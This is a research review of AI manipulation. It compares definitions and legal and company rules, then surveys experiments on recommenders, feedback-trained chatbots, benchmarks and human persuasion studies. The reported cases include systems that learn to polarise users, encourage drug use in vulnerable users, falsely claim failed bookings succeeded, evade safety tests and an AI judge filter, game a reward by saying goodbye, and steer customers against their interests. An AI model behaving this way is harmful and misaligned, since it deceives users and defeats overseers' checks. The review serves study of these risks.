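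Their definition includes the word "deliberately", so it again depends on intent, which their measurement doesn't establish. Counting cues can show that a model often appeals to fear, but not that it does so to bypass anyone's reasoning. Some appeals to fear are also reasonable. The proxy for outcomes has a similar limit, because people may change their minds after hearing a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what they measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

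### Manipulation as an unpriced side effect

In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that prices don't reflect, such as smoke from a factory. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the idea to changes in what people want. It starts from the classical theorem that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient distribution of goods through markets once it has redistributed wealth. A distribution is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem relies on people's preferences to judge the result, which is a problem if an AI can alter those preferences.

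Perrier describes a person by a rule that turns her history, including the information she has received, into a ranking of options. A manipulation externality exists when another agent's action changes that rule in a way that matters for the market outcome. Let B be the set of options Alice can afford and is entitled to, P the options she strictly prefers to what she has, and P′ the same set after the AI has acted. The change matters if

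P′ ∩ B ≠ P ∩ B,

and if nobody anticipated it, priced it, compensated for it or regulated it through a system of rights. Suppose Alice can afford either takeaways or home-cooked meals, prefers to cook, and does. No option in B is better by her lights. If the assistant soothes her until she would rather have takeaways, there is now something in B that she prefers to what she has, and the market outcome no longer holds.

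Changes that come from a person's own "admissible learning" or from public information don't count. That exception seems necessary, but deciding which learning is admissible would raise the usual disagreements about manipulation again.

A change also counts as benign if, after it, the person still likes what she has at least as much as anything else she can afford. Suppose villagers without clean water can't afford a well and already have the best life they can pay for. If an AI gets them to stop minding the lack of clean water, they still prefer nothing else within their means, so there is no manipulation externality. That result is correct for Perrier's purpose, which is to determine whether markets can still sustain a given outcome. But it means the definition misses an AI that makes people content with little, because it only covers changes that make people want something else they can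 afford.

### Legal and company rules

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems. Franklin and colleagues quote the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It covered subliminal techniques, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, whose aim or effect was to distort a person's behaviour to a significant degree. The technique had to impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that was likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act itself applies only to practices that "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm, so it defines the offence mainly by outcome.

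The word "purposefully" in the draft suggests that intent is required, but covering techniques that merely have this effect seems to remove that requirement. Franklin and colleagues propose reading "purposefully" in the behavioural sense used by Carroll and colleagues, which would let a regulator apply it to a system without a mind. They also want "subliminal" to cover cases where a person sees a message but is unaware of how it influences them.

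Their most important criticism is that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences. An AI could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only years later, when the connection would be hard to prove. In Alice's case, for example, no single conversation leads her to a harmful decision, but after a year of soothing she makes hundreds of unhealthy decisions and endorses them all.

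Company rules can be stricter than laws because enforcing them doesn't require proving harm in court. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest where this is "accurate and relevant", but should never use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The rule makes no exception for good outcomes, and the constitution forbids even white lies.

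The constitution has a separate test for deception, which it describes as creating false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". One could apply the same test to soothing. Alice would not consent at the start of the story, though by the end she might not object.

Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. So the constitution combines concern for welfare with a limit on method, as a defender of welfare objectives might propose. Non-manipulation is one of the honesty norms, which Anthropic wants to work almost like hard constraints (things Claude must never do), but it isn't a hard constraint itself. These norms cover only what Claude itself asserts, and separate rules about harm apply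 if a user asks for help manipulating someone else. Businesses that build products on Claude can't have it psychologically manipulate users "against their own interests", for instance by creating false urgency.

Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. The constitution is therefore evidence of the company's aims, and finding out how far it has achieved them requires experiments. OpenAI and Meta also refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in their public documents, according to Akbulut and colleagues.

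### The definitions applied to Alice

We can compare the definitions using three cases. In the first, Alice's assistant soothes her by telling her, without evidence, that she is probably fine, and by changing the subject whenever she mentions her test results. It does this with most users because it scores well that way, and she doesn't notice. The second case is the same, except that the soothing fails. In the third, Alice is happily living on burgers, and an assistant trained to improve her health exaggerates the risks of her diet until she eats better.

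| Definition or rule | Soothing works and she eats badly | Soothing fails | Exaggeration works and she eats well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, intent and covertness (Carroll and colleagues, earlier version) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Kenton and co-authors | Manipulative | Not manipulative, since there is no response to benefit from | Manipulative |
| Google DeepMind's scheme (Akbulut and colleagues) | Process harm and outcome harm | Process harm only | Process harm only |
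| Manipulation externality (Perrier) | Yes | No | Yes, unless priced, compensated or covered by rights |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely | Not on Alice's case alone | Not prohibited |
| Claude's constitution (Anthropic) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The failed attempt counts as manipulation under definitions based on what the system does, but not under those based on what happens to Alice. As the last column shows, only the law clearly allows manipulation for a good cause.

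If the assistant openly tells her that it is soothing her, this is not manipulation under the definition that requires covertness, just as it was not under the hidden influence account. If she objects and the assistant carries on, Carroll and colleagues would call this coercion, which seems too strong when she could close the app. Under the DeepMind scheme, the assistant is still manipulating her, because it keeps telling her without evidence that she is fine.

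The difference between process and outcome is especially important for a system that maximises welfare. If the system measures Alice's welfare correctly and cares only about her, it will never knowingly leave her worse off overall, so a rule against outcome harm forbids nothing that its objective favours. Only a rule about the process can restrain it. If the system instead measures her welfare by how satisfied she ends up, a regulator who used the same measure would find no outcome harm in the first column either.

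### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

All these process rules rely on phrases such as "bypass their rational agency". In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that such phrases assume a mistaken picture of free will. He doubts that manipulation has what alignment researchers call a "True Name", a precise definition that would still work if a very capable AI searched for ways around it.

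His argument starts from how people explain behaviour. When a woman reaches for a cup of coffee, an observer can predict that she will drink it, but not each movement she will make. The observer concludes that she wants the coffee, and treats that want as a starting point with no cause behind it. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the event back to what Bob wanted and say that he manipulated her. People reason the same way when they decide who is responsible after someone tricks another person into robbing a bank.

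But wants do have causes, including hormones, upbringing and other people's remarks. The more of these causes an observer can see, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice came from the person herself. Byrnes expects a capable AI to see many of them. He compares the free-will picture to the impression that the moon follows people as they walk at night. A NASA engineer can have that impression and still calculate lunar orbits, because she doesn't use it at work. An AI might likewise keep an intuitive concept of manipulation but plan with a much more accurate model of people that doesn't include it.

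Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He finds no help in proposals to limit an AI's overall impact, because good advice can change a life as much as brainwashing does. He finds no help in game theory either, because it usually takes people's goals as given.

One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't need free will. Suppose an AI tells someone falsehoods or half-truths, which predictably give her false beliefs, and she then acts in a way that serves the AI's preferences and not her own. This description doesn't require her choice to be uncaused. I think this definition works for deception, which may be most of what people worry about today. It doesn't cover an AI that changes what she wants by telling her true things.

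Another commenter argued that a precise concept of manipulation probably exists, because any general intelligence would need it. A mind solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one smaller problem could take over the part working on another, the mind would keep losing track of its goals. So its parts must have some way of not manipulating each other, and different kinds of mind may well arrive at the same way. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the concept.

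Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone trying to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes so that she can look nice tonight won't shrink it on high heat, because she keeps the evening in mind. The commenter objected that people often do become absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Another person pointed out that someone hungry will set a reminder to buy food, but won't consider making herself sick so that she buys more of it. A concept of legitimate influence on oneself might explain the difference.

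Even if this argument is right, it may not help Alice much. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, so we can call it interference when a part works against that goal. Byrnes similarly notes that an AI that wants only paperclips can easily define manipulation of itself as anything that makes it want fewer paperclips. But people are still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because of how someone else is affecting that process.

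The most practical reply was that people don't need a perfect definition because they can judge what is manipulative themselves. A user could tell an AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. One commenter imagined an AI that likes pink ponies and admits that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, so the user can tell it to stop. Anthropic's approach is broadly similar, since it generally prefers training good judgement to training strict rules.

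A critic of this reply worried that an AI which really wanted ponies would look for methods that its user would have called manipulative if told about them beforehand, but wouldn't at the time. It might also keep her from asking the awkward question. Others noted that people who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes conclude later that the therapist or coach manipulated them, so consent at the start doesn't settle whether they were manipulated.

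The defender of human judgement accepted part of this and distinguished two kinds of AI. If an AI's main goal is to follow instructions, "don't manipulate me by my own standards" is another instruction. If its main goal is to bring about good lives, its preference against manipulation has to outweigh everything it could achieve by manipulating people, and its developers have to hope that training made that preference strong enough.

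## Experiments that train or test AI systems without human participants

Researchers can use simulated users to study whether training leads a system to manipulate people, without exposing anyone to manipulation. They write rules for how these users respond and change, reward the system for clicks or approval, and look at what it learns. The rules largely determine in advance whether manipulation increases the system's reward.

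### Recommenders with simulated users

The early experiments concerned recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news site that predicted which articles its visitors would click. Visitors became more interested in the topic of whichever article the site put at the top, and those who disliked that article came back less often. The site could therefore make its predictions more accurate either by learning about its visitors or by changing who visited and what they liked.

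Each system learned only from its latest prediction, so its training did not reward changing visitors to make later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues then trained twenty systems side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This favoured systems whose visitors had become easier to predict, and visitors' interests drifted faster and further than they did without selection. Among systems of equal accuracy, selection increased the drift only above about 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't take advantage of changes in visitors' interests. Training a system only on immediate results is therefore not enough to prevent behaviour that improves its later results if developers select among versions of it by their performance.

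Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a system recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumed, loosely based on research about social media, that left-wing and right-wing users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on their own side's. With four of the five users, the system learned a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles and right-wing users left-wing ones, even though they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it collected clicks from a user who was now more partisan. The fifth user was a centrist whose views the system couldn't shift, and it recommended the articles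 she liked.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Yet the system learned to polarise people every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so manipulation didn't have to be much better than the harmless alternative for training to produce it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes in preferences before anyone deployed a recommender. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to estimate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then scored recommendations by three sets of preferences: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items.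 These roughly match the real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward objectives, respectively, in the 2024 comparison.

A recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement alone scored 7.49 on engagement but −0.08 and −1.09 on the other two measures, so users would originally have found its choices worthless. Training on all three measures lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. This increase is expected, because the second recommender was trained to maximise the total. A more encouraging result is that the total was still 15.52 when training used the model learned from past records, without access to the simulation's true rules. The method still assumed that the designers knew how users choose among items given their preferences. The simulation also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive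 to move users towards those preferences.

### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

The main experiment with language models is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. These ratings stood in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI later linked to GPT-4o's flattery. After each round of conversations, Williams and colleagues trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

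There were four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in all. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that he is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the temptation | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where he can't see it | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk him out of the trip |
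| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience he has if he tries it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

Before this training, the model had behaved almost harmlessly in most of these settings, although it already agreed with users' politics too often. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model produced random variations on its usual replies, and training reinforced those that users rated highly, so it learned to manipulate people without being shown how. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

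In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking setting, because users cannot see that the tool failed, but much less so for therapy, where many people would appreciate an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with mostly sensible users. Background descriptions implied that the few vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible.

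A model that couldn't tell its users apart would have got better ratings by treating them all well, because encouraging drug use in a hundred conversations would please two people and annoy ninety-eight. A model that can recognise those two people encourages drug use only with them and gets good ratings from everyone. The ability to personalise replies therefore lets a model improve its ratings through manipulation even where few people respond to it.

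It also makes the manipulation hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, even in models trained entirely on vulnerable users. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues also gave a model trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users a private space to reason in before replying. When it encouraged harmful behaviour, it almost always justified this by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive people for their own good. Training had rewarded only ratings, even though this reasoning sounds like that of the welfare optimiser in the philosophical argument. Williams and colleagues call it motivated reasoning, since the model found a justification for whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the situation.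 They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. A model's statement that it is acting for someone's good is poor evidence of what its training optimised.

Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated users unrealistically have a good experience whenever they take the harmful step. They argue that the 2 per cent result makes this less important, because a small minority of real users who rate replies in this way would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. The study therefore does not test the theoretical prediction that long horizons favour influence.

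### Two safeguards and their side effects

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the model's behaviour safe while it learned from users by mixing standard safety examples into each round, up to three quarters of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was under control.

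Before training, the researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove any it considered harmful. They tried giving this judge a written set of principles, having it rate harm on a five-point scale, and training the model against the conversations the judge flagged. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to make users doubt whether they should travel, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York, which the judge was less likely to flag.

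In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline cases that the judge let through.

### Later training studies

No one seems to have published a direct replication of this experiment by late 2026. Researchers remain interested in training with simulated users, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds it promising.

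In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to receive more "love" reactions. People tend to leave this reaction as they finish a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2 per cent with moderate training and 2.8 per cent with aggressive training. It sometimes said goodbye to users who had typed only "ok" or gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

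This exploit was silly but didn't involve manipulation, and it ended conversations that a system trained on engagement would have prolonged. In both studies, the systems learned a shortcut to approval. It was harmful in one study and harmless in the other because different behaviours happened to earn approval.

### Tests of finished models

Training experiments show what can go wrong, but not how commercial models behave after their developers' own training. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit "dark patterns", the manipulative design tricks common on websites. Other language models judged the replies. On average, 48 per cent of replies contained the pattern being tested, and rates for individual models ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

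That average covers different behaviours. Models changed the meaning of a text they were supposed to summarise or rephrase in 79 per cent of cases and tried to build a friendship with the user in 77 per cent, but showed flattering dishonesty in only 13 per cent. One of the six categories, harmful output such as advice on crime, isn't manipulation of the user. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

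*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including much newer ones. Each model played a company's customer assistant and advised customers on up to 540 everyday choices between two options. The researchers first recorded which option the model recommended, then instructed it to get customers to choose the other one and hid this instruction from customers. In the paper's example, a customer who says that money is extremely tight asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model recommended the voucher and gave her tight finances as the reason.

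The nine open-source models pushed the company's option in 54 per cent of replies with an instruction and 14 per cent without one. The Gemini models did so in 87 to 91 per cent of replies, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in no more than about 2 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models single out vulnerable people by comparing customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was no issue. They measured how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option. In the open-source models, the instruction raised this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money. The difference was 21.6 points in the newest Gemini model they tested. Anxious customers also fared worse than calm ones. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject did not fare worse than knowledgeable ones, and the open-source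 models used their situation slightly less.

GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, exploited customers less when they were short of money. In one case it advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Differences this large between models suggest that developers can reduce this exploitation. However, the test measures whether a model obeys a company that wants to manipulate people, not whether it would manipulate anyone without such an instruction.

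Jiang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that AI judges can reliably filter out manipulative replies. They asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Both were right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79 per cent. Detecting this kind of pressure seems to require examples of it, and developers may not have examples of the kinds their next model learns.

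*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for benevolent influence. It scored 25 models on six behaviours meant to support people's ability to shape their own lives, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. In one set of tests, a simulated user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit, such as money. The model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on this measure.

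An assistant that cared about people's welfare, as most people understand it, might well behave like this. Suppose someone wants to rent a more expensive flat because its number is a palindrome. A good friend would probably mention the extra rent, and a pushy one would keep bringing it up. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that such judgements are subjective and that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. None of these benchmarks measures whether a real person would change her mind, a question Akbulut and colleagues tested separately.

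### Rewards closer to welfare

Some developers have rewarded chatbots for how simulated users feel. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays the user and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The chatbot's reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores each reply 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the simulated user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative.

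*RLVER* describes this score as a proxy for simulated user satisfaction, and it covers only the conversation itself. A hedonist would still consider it a better target than a thumbs-up, but an assistant could earn a high score by telling Alice that she was probably fine, whatever her test results showed.

None of these studies trained a system on a direct measure of anyone's welfare, and no other published study appears to have done so. The chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues is strong evidence that optimisation leads to manipulation when feedback rewards it, but weak evidence about how a system that measures welfare correctly would behave. The therapist chatbot got good ratings for encouraging drug use because the ratings did not reflect the harm, which would count as a loss of welfare under almost any theory.

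The recommender simulations are closer to Alice's case, because their users' preferences actually changed and the system then satisfied the new ones. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 model, engagement represents the value a user gets from an item, judged by her preferences at the time. By that standard, the recommender that shifted users' preferences furthest from their starting point also gave them the most value.

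A more direct experiment would give each simulated person a welfare level that the researchers could read directly, and reward the system for raising it. But the researchers would have to choose a theory of welfare for the simulation, and that choice would largely determine whether manipulation could increase the reward. The experiment could still show how skilled a system must be to find a manipulative strategy, and how rare such strategies can be and still be found.

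## Controlled experiments that measure changes in people

The philosophical argument depends on the premise that an AI can change people's minds. Experiments with human participants can test this premise, while those with simulated users can't. In most of the human experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results show how much an AI can change people's minds but not whether it would have any reason to.

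### From a rating to an odds ratio

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can turn people against a new railway. They ask participants to rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot. A change in the ratings may not be due to the chatbot, because some people change their minds just from thinking about railways. The researchers therefore pick some participants at random to read a leaflet instead. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference between them at the end is due to the chatbot or to chance.

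Researchers often report the result as the gap between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as switching sides, they may use an odds ratio. Suppose 45 of 100 people switch after talking to the AI, and 30 of 100 switch after reading the leaflet. The odds of switching are 45/55, or about 0.82, with the AI and 30/70, or about 0.43, with the leaflet. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

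People in this example were only 1.5 times as likely to switch with the AI, so an odds ratio of 1.9 does not mean "almost twice as likely". The odds ratio is also imprecise with 100 people in each group. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.4, which is why the better experiments recruit thousands.

The meaning of the odds ratio depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If the leaflet also argues against the railway, the ratio measures how much more the chatbot influences people than the leaflet does, and the chatbot's total influence may be much larger.

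### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one study on each of three subjects (policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy task, people rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health task, they chose between two fictional supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

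About a third of the participants talked to the AI under "explicit steering". The AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy, and was instructed to use specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to it under "non-explicit steering", where it also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest turned over flip cards that also favoured one side.

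A participant "flipped" if she crossed the scale's midpoint to the side that the AI or the cards favoured. If she started on that side or was neutral, her belief counted as strengthened when she moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. She could then commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and commit money, by giving up part of a small bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. She learned only afterwards that the charities and products didn't exist.

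The odds ratios below compare each kind of steering with the flip cards. A dagger marks odds ratios whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04† | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79† |
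| Commitment in principle | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20† | 1.16† | 1.07† | 1.05† |
| Commitment of money | 1.25† | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16† | 1.02† |

The figure of 1.83 for flipped policy beliefs is close to the one in the invented railway example, where 46 per cent of people flipped with the AI and 31 per cent with the cards.

In the health task, non-explicit steering did worse than the cards. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement, half strengthened their preference after talking to the AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions, which made it dull to talk to. Participants in this condition rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

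The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health task, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. In finance, where the cards were analysts' opinions, they strengthened only 17 per cent of beliefs. This difference distorts comparisons between topics, because the odds ratio compares the AI with the cards. Under explicit steering, the AI strengthened 59 per cent of beliefs in health and 49 per cent in finance, yet the odds ratio is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance, in large part because the finance cards were weak.

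The effects on actions were smaller. In the policy task, about 39 per cent of people signed the petition after non-explicit steering, compared with 34 per cent after the cards. In finance, around 60 per cent staked their bonus after talking to either AI, and 52 per cent after the cards. But they staked it on whichever strategy they ended up with, so the increase may show only that a conversation made people more confident, including those who resisted the AI's advice. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants made more commitments than participants from other countries, even though the AI and the cards strengthened fewer of their beliefs.

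Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. The model detected at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Participants moved less towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear because a participant was hard to persuade.

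How often a system uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) is therefore a poor guide to how much people change as a result (its efficacy). The evidence for this is limited, because it comes from the one subject in which the researchers counted cues. Explicit steering did have a larger effect than non-explicit steering on one measure in finance and on both belief measures in health. The count is also uncertain, because the automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a harder set full of borderline cases.

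Akbulut and colleagues repeated the count with a language model playing the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. Experiments on simulated users may therefore overstate how often a model would manipulate real people.

The researchers measured all the outcomes in a single session, and they don't report asking participants whether they still stood by their new views after learning about the hidden goal. Before revealing that goal, they asked participants whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average answer in policy and finance was between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5, so participants leaned towards trusting a chatbot that had a hidden goal.

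*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a smaller trial with a better comparison, a neutral AI agent. Its 233 participants rated options in hypothetical financial and emotional dilemmas, and the researchers had decided beforehand which options were harmful. People who talked to a manipulative agent shifted their preferences towards the harmful options significantly more often than people who talked to the neutral one. This is closer to measuring outcome harm than recording a changed opinion about facial recognition, although participants did not experience the consequences of their choices.

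### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

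In these experiments, tailoring messages with personal information about the participant increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, worked worse than that. Opinions also moved more when a model made more checkable claims.

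When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, and don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

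In one part of this work, Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to an influence objective on real people. They trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. With a small model that can run on a laptop, the method raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial system.

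Nobody told the system to mislead people, and most of its claims were true. On Klenk's account it would still count as manipulative, because it chose each reply for its effect and not to show the participant what reasons she had. If manipulation is defined as trickery, only the false claims would count.

One month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect on their opinions remained. This suggests that they were not just trying to please the researchers, but the study measured only their opinions, not whether they were glad to have changed them.

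### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

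| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

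The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between several possible reasons why 37 claims persuade better than 12. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two explanations, participants are responding to reasons. The third is closer to getting around their reasoning, but it would produce the same rating. Participants were also poor at spotting errors,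 since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured what people did with real money, though only a small amount, and most people would regard the result as good.

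The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. People in the opinion experiments had had their conversations five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after the experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

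Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that the change is permanent, but this decay makes the participants look more like Bob, who recovers once the AI stops. A system would have to keep influencing such people, which makes influence less worthwhile. However, each participant discussed a given issue for only about a quarter of an hour, and an assistant could return to the subject every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

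### Writing with an opinionated assistant

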